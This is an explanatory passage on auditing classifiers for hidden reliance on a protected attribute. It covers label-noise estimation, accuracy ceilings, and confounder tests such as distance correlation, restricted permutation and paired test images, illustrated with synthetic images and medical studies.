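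Because the colour follows the label recorded after flipping, it also indicates which labels were probably flipped. The errors are random with respect to shape but not colour, so the formula for random flips works for the blind ceiling but fails for a network that uses colour. On the training images, predicting from colour alone matches 85% of the recorded labels but only 67.5% of the original ones. The greyscale network's 73.0% accuracy on test images corresponds to about 96% on the original labels. Scoring it against the original labels without changing the ceiling would make it appear to exceed the ceiling by 21 points.

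### Measuring the noise rate

The most direct way to measure label noise is to label the cases again, which can take a lot of work. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years checking 400,000 scanned documents. They found that some documents belonged to a different category, some to none, and some to several. Only the first kind of error resembles a flipped label. A document that fits no category, for example, has no true label.

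New labels can also be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two human relabellings of the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In one, people marked every object from scratch, and 11.1% of the original labels counted as wrong. In the other, people accepted or rejected categories suggested by a set of models, and the figure was 15.7%. The two relabellings agreed on only 86% of the photographs about whether the original label was right. So even complete relabelling can leave the noise rate uncertain by several points. On the two-class synthetic images, the difference between 11.1% and 15.7% would move the ceiling by 3 points.

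The cases to relabel should be a random sample, because label errors are more common among the cases that classifiers get wrong. Guo found that 61% of the labels were wrong among photographs that all 66 classifiers in a set had misclassified. An auditor who took that for the general rate would set the ceiling far too low. If the auditor checks only 400 random cases and finds errors in 10% of them, the margin of error is about ±3 points. The lowest plausible rate is then about 7%, which puts the safe ceiling on the synthetic images at 78.6%.

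With 400 cases relabelled, the auditor may not need the correction. The auditor can use those cases as a clean test set and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with the ceiling for clean labels. If the new labels are right, this test is far more powerful than one that uses thousands of noisy cases and a cautious ceiling.

Automated checks are cheaper but can miss many wrong labels. In a sample from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard for models to classify, one person judged 10% of the labels to be wrong. The two AI models that Guo used as judges flagged 4.0% and missed most of the errors. People also miss errors. For part of another benchmark, Guo's estimate rose from 41% to 57% after correcting for errors the annotator had overlooked.

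Underestimates like these at least raise the ceiling, which makes a blind classifier less likely to be wrongly flagged as using the attribute. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports its error rate as a minimum. Its labelling agents recomputed the answers to 1,047 medical calculations and reached a clear majority on 887. Counting only errors among those 887, at least 27.3% of all the original answers were probably wrong, and a separate audit found 26.6%. If the new answers are right and the errors behave like random flips, an auditor can use this minimum to set a safe ceiling.

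#### Comparing several annotators

When several people label the same cases, their disagreements show how often they make mistakes. Suppose two annotators each err at the same rate *e*, independently, on a task with two classes. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If they disagree on 18% of cases, *e* is 10%.

Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, reviews more general methods, many of which build on work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. Their procedure starts without any true labels and alternates between estimating those labels and estimating each annotator's error rates, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. Combining annotators also reduces the noise, and Su shows that several mediocre ones can be as informative as one expert. If three annotators each err independently 10% of the time, their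 majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. An auditor who uses the majority vote as the label has to use its error rate in the formula. The votes can also serve as soft labels, which Ishida and colleagues use to estimate the ceiling directly.

Most of the methods that Su reviews assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but they may all miss the same faint tumour. Suppose each of two annotators is wrong 10% of the time, but half of those mistakes are on cases that fool them both. They will disagree on only about 9.5% of cases, and the calculation above will give a noise rate of 5%. The ceiling on the synthetic images would then be 80% instead of 76.7%, which again makes the test less likely to conclude wrongly that a classifier uses the attribute.

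#### Estimating noise from a model

Some methods use a trained model to find label noise. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* estimates a dataset's noise rate from a network's test accuracy. This may be useful elsewhere, but it is circular here because it attributes the network's errors to noise. If an attribute-blind network scored 83.3% on perfectly labelled synthetic images, the method would estimate a noise rate of about 9%. The auditor would then lower the ceiling to 77.2% and wrongly conclude that the network uses the protected attribute, because its accuracy exceeds that ceiling.

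*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) looks for label errors in each protected group separately. The method collects a network's predictions for images it has not trained on and counts the places where the network confidently disagrees with the label. A disagreement is confident if the network gives the other label a probability at least as high as the average it gives that label in cases that carry it.

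They warn that a systematic error in the network can distort the result, as the example of the overlooked women shows. A well-calibrated network that recognises sex would give every ill woman a 60% probability of a "healthy" record. The average for patients whose records say "healthy" is 91%, so none of these women would count as a confident disagreement. The method would report no errors, even though 15% of the labels are wrong.

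### Judging fairness against biased labels

Several recent studies test how far biased labels distort other measures of fairness. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, took records of students and lowered the scores of one sex before deciding who had passed. They trained models on these biased labels, with and without eight methods for reducing bias, and evaluated each model against both the biased and the original labels. Measures that compare predictions with labels, including accuracy and equalised odds, gave different results on the two sets of labels, while demographic parity, which doesn't use labels, gave the same result on both.

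The methods' rankings also changed. On one set of course records, the two methods that came closest to the original labels did poorly on the biased ones. Some methods that did well on the biased labels, including removing the student's sex from the data, were much less accurate on the original ones. The group with lowered scores made up 82% of the students, so a model without access to sex probably learned to predict lower scores for everyone.

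Biased labels can also do damage after training, when developers choose the cut-off above which a model gives a positive answer. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the images by make of scanner, and a network could tell the three makes apart perfectly. For one make, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest category from "dense" to "not dense". They then set the cut-off so that 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set would be false positives.

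When the scanner with altered labels was the most common one, the network found 89.8% of that scanner's truly dense images with a cut-off from clean validation labels, but only 51.8% with a cut-off from biased ones. The mislabelled dense images had counted as false positives, so the researchers' rule set a stricter cut-off. When the scanner was the rarest one, the network found only 75.0% of its dense images even with clean validation labels, compared with 92.3% after training on clean labels. The single cut-off depended mainly on the other scanners' images.

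Noise in the labels can also make a small difference between groups look more certain. Juni and colleagues ran 63 statistical tests for differences by age, sex and race. None was significant when they used the experts' outlines, but 11 were significant when they used the second network's, all for age. The gap between age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, but the scores within each group varied only about a quarter as much, so the tests detected a difference too small to matter clinically.

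Legast and colleagues recommend testing on fair labels even when the training labels are biased. That is clearly right for measuring harm, but it can fail to detect that a classifier uses a protected attribute. For example, the classifier that calls every woman healthy is 75% accurate on the true labels, well below the attribute-blind ceiling of 100%. It exceeds the ceiling only when tested on the doctors' records. So it's worth keeping the original records and running the test on both sets of labels.

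Sometimes the true labels are unavailable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Analysts judged it by whether the police arrested a defendant again within two years. Relabelling arrest records can't show who committed a crime, and the errors may well depend on race or neighbourhood. An auditor can still calculate a ceiling for predicting arrests and test whether a program exceeds it, but the result won't show whether the program exceeds the ceiling for predicting crimes.

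## Other tests to run alongside

The ceiling test misses a classifier that classifies the synthetic images using only $\sigma_B$, because its accuracy of 83.3% equals the blind ceiling. An auditor who knows the attribute for each test case, or who can change it, can detect this classifier in other ways.

These other tests address two separate questions: whether a model's features contain the attribute, and whether its decisions depend on it.

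### What the features contain

The distance correlation, dcor², addresses the first question. To calculate it for a set of images, the auditor takes these steps:

1. For every pair of images, measure the distance between their features and the difference between their values of $\sigma_B$. This gives two tables of distances.
2. In each table, subtract the row average and the column average from every entry, then add the overall average.
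3. Call the resulting tables *A* and *B*, and calculate

$$\text{dcor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

The result is high when images with similar values of $\sigma_B$ also have similar features. In a small sample it is above zero even for unrelated variables, so it helps to compare it with its values after shuffling $\sigma_B$ among the images.

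The auditor should calculate dcor² separately within each class. Over the whole synthetic dataset, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ have an ordinary correlation of 0.57, so even features that contained only $\sigma_A$ would appear to depend on $\sigma_B$.

Even within classes, a high dcor² doesn't show that the network uses the attribute. Suppose a network's features are $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and its final layer gives $\sigma_B$ a weight of zero. The features depend strongly on $\sigma_B$, but it has no effect on the decisions.

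*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) benchmarks ways to prevent shortcuts. In one task, networks learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In 95% of the training images, low digits had thin strokes and high digits had thick ones. Müller and Berens then tested each network on "inverted" images, where most low digits were thick and most high digits were thin. They also checked how often a simple classifier could identify the stroke style from the features that the network used for the digit task.

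| Network | Style identified from features | AUC on inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.88 |
| Trained on rebalanced data | 84% | 0.97 |
| Rebalanced, with a penalty meant to separate style from digit | 98% | 0.97 |

The two rebalanced networks encoded style more clearly than the ordinary one, but the reversal harmed them less. An auditor who ranked the three networks by how clearly their features encoded style would have put them in the wrong order.

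### Whether predictions depend on the attribute

The *partial confounder test*, from Spisak (2021), in *Statistical Quantification of Confounding Bias in Predictive Modelling*, examines the predictions themselves. Its null hypothesis is that predictions and confounder are independent once the true label is known. For a classifier's answers, this is the same condition as equalised odds. The test works as follows:

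1. Estimate how the confounder varies with the true label.
2. Make many shuffled copies of the confounder by swapping values between people, favouring swaps that preserve its relation to the label.
3. Calculate R², the share of variation explained, between the predictions and the real confounder, and again for each shuffled copy.
4. Take the share of copies whose R² is at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value.

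The test doesn't need the model's internals or any retraining. It assumes nothing about how the predictions are distributed, but it does assume that the cases are independent and that the first step describes the confounder well. If the label is binary, the auditor can avoid the second assumption by shuffling the confounder separately within each class.

In Spisak's simulations, when a confounder explained about 4% of the variation in predictions, the test detected it at least 94% of the time with 1,000 cases. When a confounder explained about 12%, the test detected it between 75% and 98% of the time with 100 cases.

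Spisak also applied the test to a model that predicted autism from the brain activity of 866 people. The predictions depended on both the imaging centre and how much people moved in the scanner (p < 0.0001 for each). ComBat, a method that adjusts for differences between groups of scans, left no detectable dependence on movement (p = 0.59) but some on the centre (p = 0.009).

Another common correction, which subtracts the part of each feature that movement predicts, increased the share of variation in the predictions that movement explained from 11% to 36% and reversed the direction of the relation. The model's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Someone who looked only at performance might have attributed that fall to the removal of the confounder.

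The companion *full confounder test* instead shuffles the true labels while preserving their relation to the confounder. Its null hypothesis is that the predictions carry no information about the label beyond what the confounder provides. The test did not reject this hypothesis for the badly corrected autism model (p = 0.1), so the model may have learned little except movement.

#### Where the partial test and the ceiling test disagree

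The partial confounder test can flag a blind classifier. In the 1,000-patient example, the best blind rule identifies eight in nine of the younger ill patients and none of the older ones. The test would find a strong dependence on age, although the rule never uses age.

The equalised odds test can also pass a classifier that uses age, such as the one that deliberately misdiagnoses one in nine older patients to meet the criterion. The ceiling test detects that classifier because its accuracy is 88.9%, above the age-blind ceiling of 80%.

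Predictions can also reflect signs of age that a comparison with recorded age doesn't reveal. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, August 2026) proves that a model can remain biased by a variable even when its predictions are uncorrelated with it. For example, a network may predict a higher risk for people whose brains look old. If a developer subtracts the average prediction for each actual age, the predictions no longer rise with age, but someone whose brain looks old *for their age* still gets a higher predicted risk.

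### Retraining to see what an algorithm learns

*Restricted permutation* tests a learning algorithm instead of one finished classifier. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide people into levels of the confounder, such as age bands.
2. Shuffle the labels among people in the same level, in both the training and the test data.
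3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled labels and record its test score.
4. Repeat many times and average the scores.

The shuffling is meant to destroy the direct link between input and label while keeping the link through the confounder. If the algorithm has not learned the confounding signal, which is the null hypothesis, the average AUC should be about 0.5.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this on a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease that recorded people's motion as they walked. The patients tended to be older than the controls. Two kinds of classifier had AUCs above 0.81, but when the researchers shuffled the labels within each combination of age band and sex, the average AUC was still about 0.7 (p < 10⁻¹⁶). They estimated that the AUC without confounding would be about 0.66. When they matched patients and controls for age and sex, the average AUC with shuffled labels fell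 to about 0.5.

The test needs a large test set and narrow enough levels. With only two age bands, it missed much of the confounding in the Parkinson's data. More shuffles can make even a tiny effect statistically significant, so Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, uses as many shuffles as there are test cases.

In *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019) point out a more basic problem. If the confounder nearly determines the label, shuffling labels within its levels leaves most of them unchanged, so the algorithm can still learn the legitimate signal. In their simulations, the test indicated confounding from a variable that had no effect on the input.

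The synthetic images show how large this error can be. Suppose the auditor shuffles the group labels within three bands of $\sigma_B$: below 3, between 3 and 4, and above 4. Only the labels in the middle band can change. The highest possible accuracies are:

| What the network can read | Original labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only $\sigma_A$ | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Only $\sigma_B$ | 83.3% | 83.3% |
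| Both | 94.4% | 83.3% |

A network trained on images without the $\sigma_B$ spot would still score 72.2% on shuffled labels, far above the 50% expected under the null hypothesis. The rate of false alarms in Chaibub Neto's simulations was correct, but in the simulations without confounding, the confounder was also unrelated to the label, so this problem could not arise. In the Parkinson's data, age and disease were strongly related, and part of the average of 0.7 may reflect the disease.

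The *drop* in accuracy after shuffling is more informative here. The network that can read only $\sigma_B$ loses no accuracy, which suggests that it learned nothing else.

#### The confounding index

Ferrari and colleagues propose a different measure, the *confounding index*. It describes how easily a variable could mislead an algorithm, whatever the association in the original data:

1. Build training sets of equal size in which the label and the confounder range from unrelated to perfectly linked.
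2. Train a classifier on each set. Measure its AUC on new cases that follow the link and on new cases that reverse it.
3. Average the gap between the two AUCs over all strengths of the link.
4. Repeat with the link in the opposite direction and take the larger result.

An index of 0 means the variable has no effect, and 1 means even a slight link misleads the classifier completely. As the link gets stronger, the AUC should rise on the cases that follow it and fall on those that reverse it. If this doesn't happen for either direction of the link, the index is undefined. The index has no null hypothesis or p-value.

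For classifiers that predicted autism from brain measurements, Ferrari and colleagues found an index of 0.01 for handedness, 0.43 for sex, 0.54 for the scanning site and above 0.6 for an age difference of about 11 years. They conclude that studies which recruit only right-handed people may be excluding others for no good reason.

The index needs a lot of data because the researchers must match people on every other likely confounder. Matching for the sex comparison left about 150 of the 2,226 people in the databases.

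### Changing the attribute in the test data

The most direct way to test whether decisions depend on an attribute is to change the attribute and see whether the decisions change. Shah and colleagues did this by dimming the $\sigma_B$ spot in their test images. Suppose a classifier answers "group 2" whenever $\sigma_B$ is above 3.5. Dimming the spot to three-quarters of its strength would lower the classifier's accuracy from 83.3% to 72.2%. At half strength, it would answer "group 1" for every image, and its accuracy would be 50%. A network that uses only $\sigma_A$ would stay at 83.3%.

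Exchanging $\sigma_B$ spots between randomly chosen images avoids unfamiliar, very dim spots, although some combinations of spots will still be new to the network.

#### Rebalancing real data

When an auditor can't edit the protected attribute in the input, such as a person's age in a brain scan, they can choose test subjects so that the attribute is unrelated to the label. Pfeuffer and colleagues trained networks to predict high alcohol consumption from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health database. They resampled the training data to create a strong link between age and drinking, and the test data to remove any link. On this balanced test set, an ordinary network trained on the skewed data had an AUC of about 0.62, compared with about 0.70 for one trained on balanced data.

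The difference shows how much learning the link with age hurts performance. Measuring it requires classifiers trained on two different training sets, so an auditor with only one finished classifier can't do it. That auditor can instead compare the classifier's performance on the original test set and on a balanced one.

This simpler comparison can miss a shortcut, as Müller and Berens found with chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on data where 95% of the images followed a link between the disease and the patient's sex. They then tested them on the original test set, a balanced set and an inverted set:

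| Network | Original | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Trained on rebalanced data | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalanced, with a distance correlation penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The ordinary network performed equally well on the original and balanced sets, probably because sex and disease were only weakly linked in the original test set. The shortcut became obvious only on a set with the link reversed, so it's worth building an inverted set as well as a balanced one.

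Both kinds of set require people who break the usual pattern. In the synthetic dataset, a balanced test set can contain only the third of images with $\sigma_B$ between 3 and 4, where both groups occur. On those, the $\sigma_B$-only classifier scores 50% and the best blind network still scores 83.3%. Resampling cannot produce an inverted set here, but someone with the program can generate one by swapping the groups' $\sigma_B$ ranges. The $\sigma_B$-only classifier would then score 16.7%.

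#### Planting a bias

Researchers can also add an artificial attribute to real scans. Müller and Berens did this with images of the retina used to detect drusen, small deposits that can be a sign of eye disease. They applied a filter that removed a narrow band of detail, and in 95% of the training images the filter and drusen were either both present or both absent.

The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.99 on unfiltered test scans and 0.92 when half the scans had the filter regardless of diagnosis. On inverted scans, its AUC averaged 0.74 but varied widely between training runs. Combining rebalancing with a distance correlation penalty kept the AUC between 0.98 and 0.99 on all three sets.

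If the auditor can plant the attribute or generate scans with a program, they can also make two versions of every test scan that differ only in the attribute. If a deterministic classifier gives the two versions different answers, the attribute must be responsible. This comparison doesn't require true labels or an accuracy ceiling. If the classifier reports probabilities or sets prices, the comparison also detects uses of the attribute that never change the best guess, as with the lender that charges one group more interest.

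The auditor could copy each synthetic image and replace the copy's $\sigma_B$ with a value from the other group's range. The $\sigma_B$-only classifier would change its answer for 72.2% of the images, while a blind network would change its answer for none of them.

An auditor can also test a training method by planting a bias in the training data. The auditor trains one network on scans with the planted bias and another on matching scans without it, then compares the two networks on the same test set. The result shows how the method handles that bias, but a real attribute may be easier or harder for a network to detect.

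### The $\sigma_B$-only classifier in every test

The table compares two classifiers that both score 83.3%, the first using only $\sigma_B$ and the second only $\sigma_A$. For the two methods that retrain, the rows describe algorithms that can learn only from the corresponding spot.

| Test | Uses only $\sigma_B$ | Uses only $\sigma_A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with a blind ceiling of 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
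| dcor² with $\sigma_B$ within each group | 1 | 0 |
| Partial confounder test: variation in answers within each group that $\sigma_B$ explains | 42% | 0% |
| Full confounder test | Finds nothing beyond $\sigma_B$ | Finds other information |
| Restricted permutation: accuracy on shuffled labels | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Confounding index | About 1 | About 0 |
| Accuracy with $\sigma_B$ at half strength | 50% | 83.3% |
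| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 50% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy with the $\sigma_B$ ranges swapped | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Answers that change between paired images | 72.2% | 0% |

Every test except the overall accuracy comparison flags the $\sigma_B$-only classifier, but restricted permutation also flags the blind one. The dcor² result suggests that a network uses $\sigma_B$ but doesn't prove it, since a network that encoded $\sigma_B$ without using it could have the same value.

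The ceiling test is still useful alongside these tests. The classifier that scores 88.9% by using age passes the partial confounder test. Age and illness are already unrelated among the 1,000 patients, so balancing the test set wouldn't reveal the problem either. If testers can't change the patients' apparent age, comparing the classifier's accuracy with the blind ceiling is the simplest way to detect its use of age.

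### Which test to use first

An auditor who has only predictions and true labels can't measure dependence on the attribute and should start with the ceiling test. If the legitimate signal is known for each case, the auditor should also test the cases where that signal is ambiguous, which exposes the $\sigma_B$-only classifier. If the classifier reports probabilities, the log-loss version of the test can detect uses of the attribute that the accuracy version misses.

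If the attribute is recorded for each test case, the partial confounder test is a good second step because it is quick and needs no retraining. A significant result means the predictions differ with the attribute among people with the same true label. The auditor must then consider whether the legitimate signal also differs in that way, as the spot does between younger and older patients. If enough people break the usual pattern, the auditor can next try balanced and inverted test sets. If the features are available, dcor² within each class can show whether the network encodes the attribute and which layers to examine.

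Restricted permutation and the confounding index are more useful to developers, who can retrain the model and want to know which variables are likely to confound it. The confounding index is the safer choice when the label and the confounder are strongly related.

An auditor who controls how the data is generated should begin with paired images, since they test the attribute's effect directly. The exact ceiling then shows whether the classifier gains accuracy from information outside the legitimate signal, including sources the auditor didn't think to vary.
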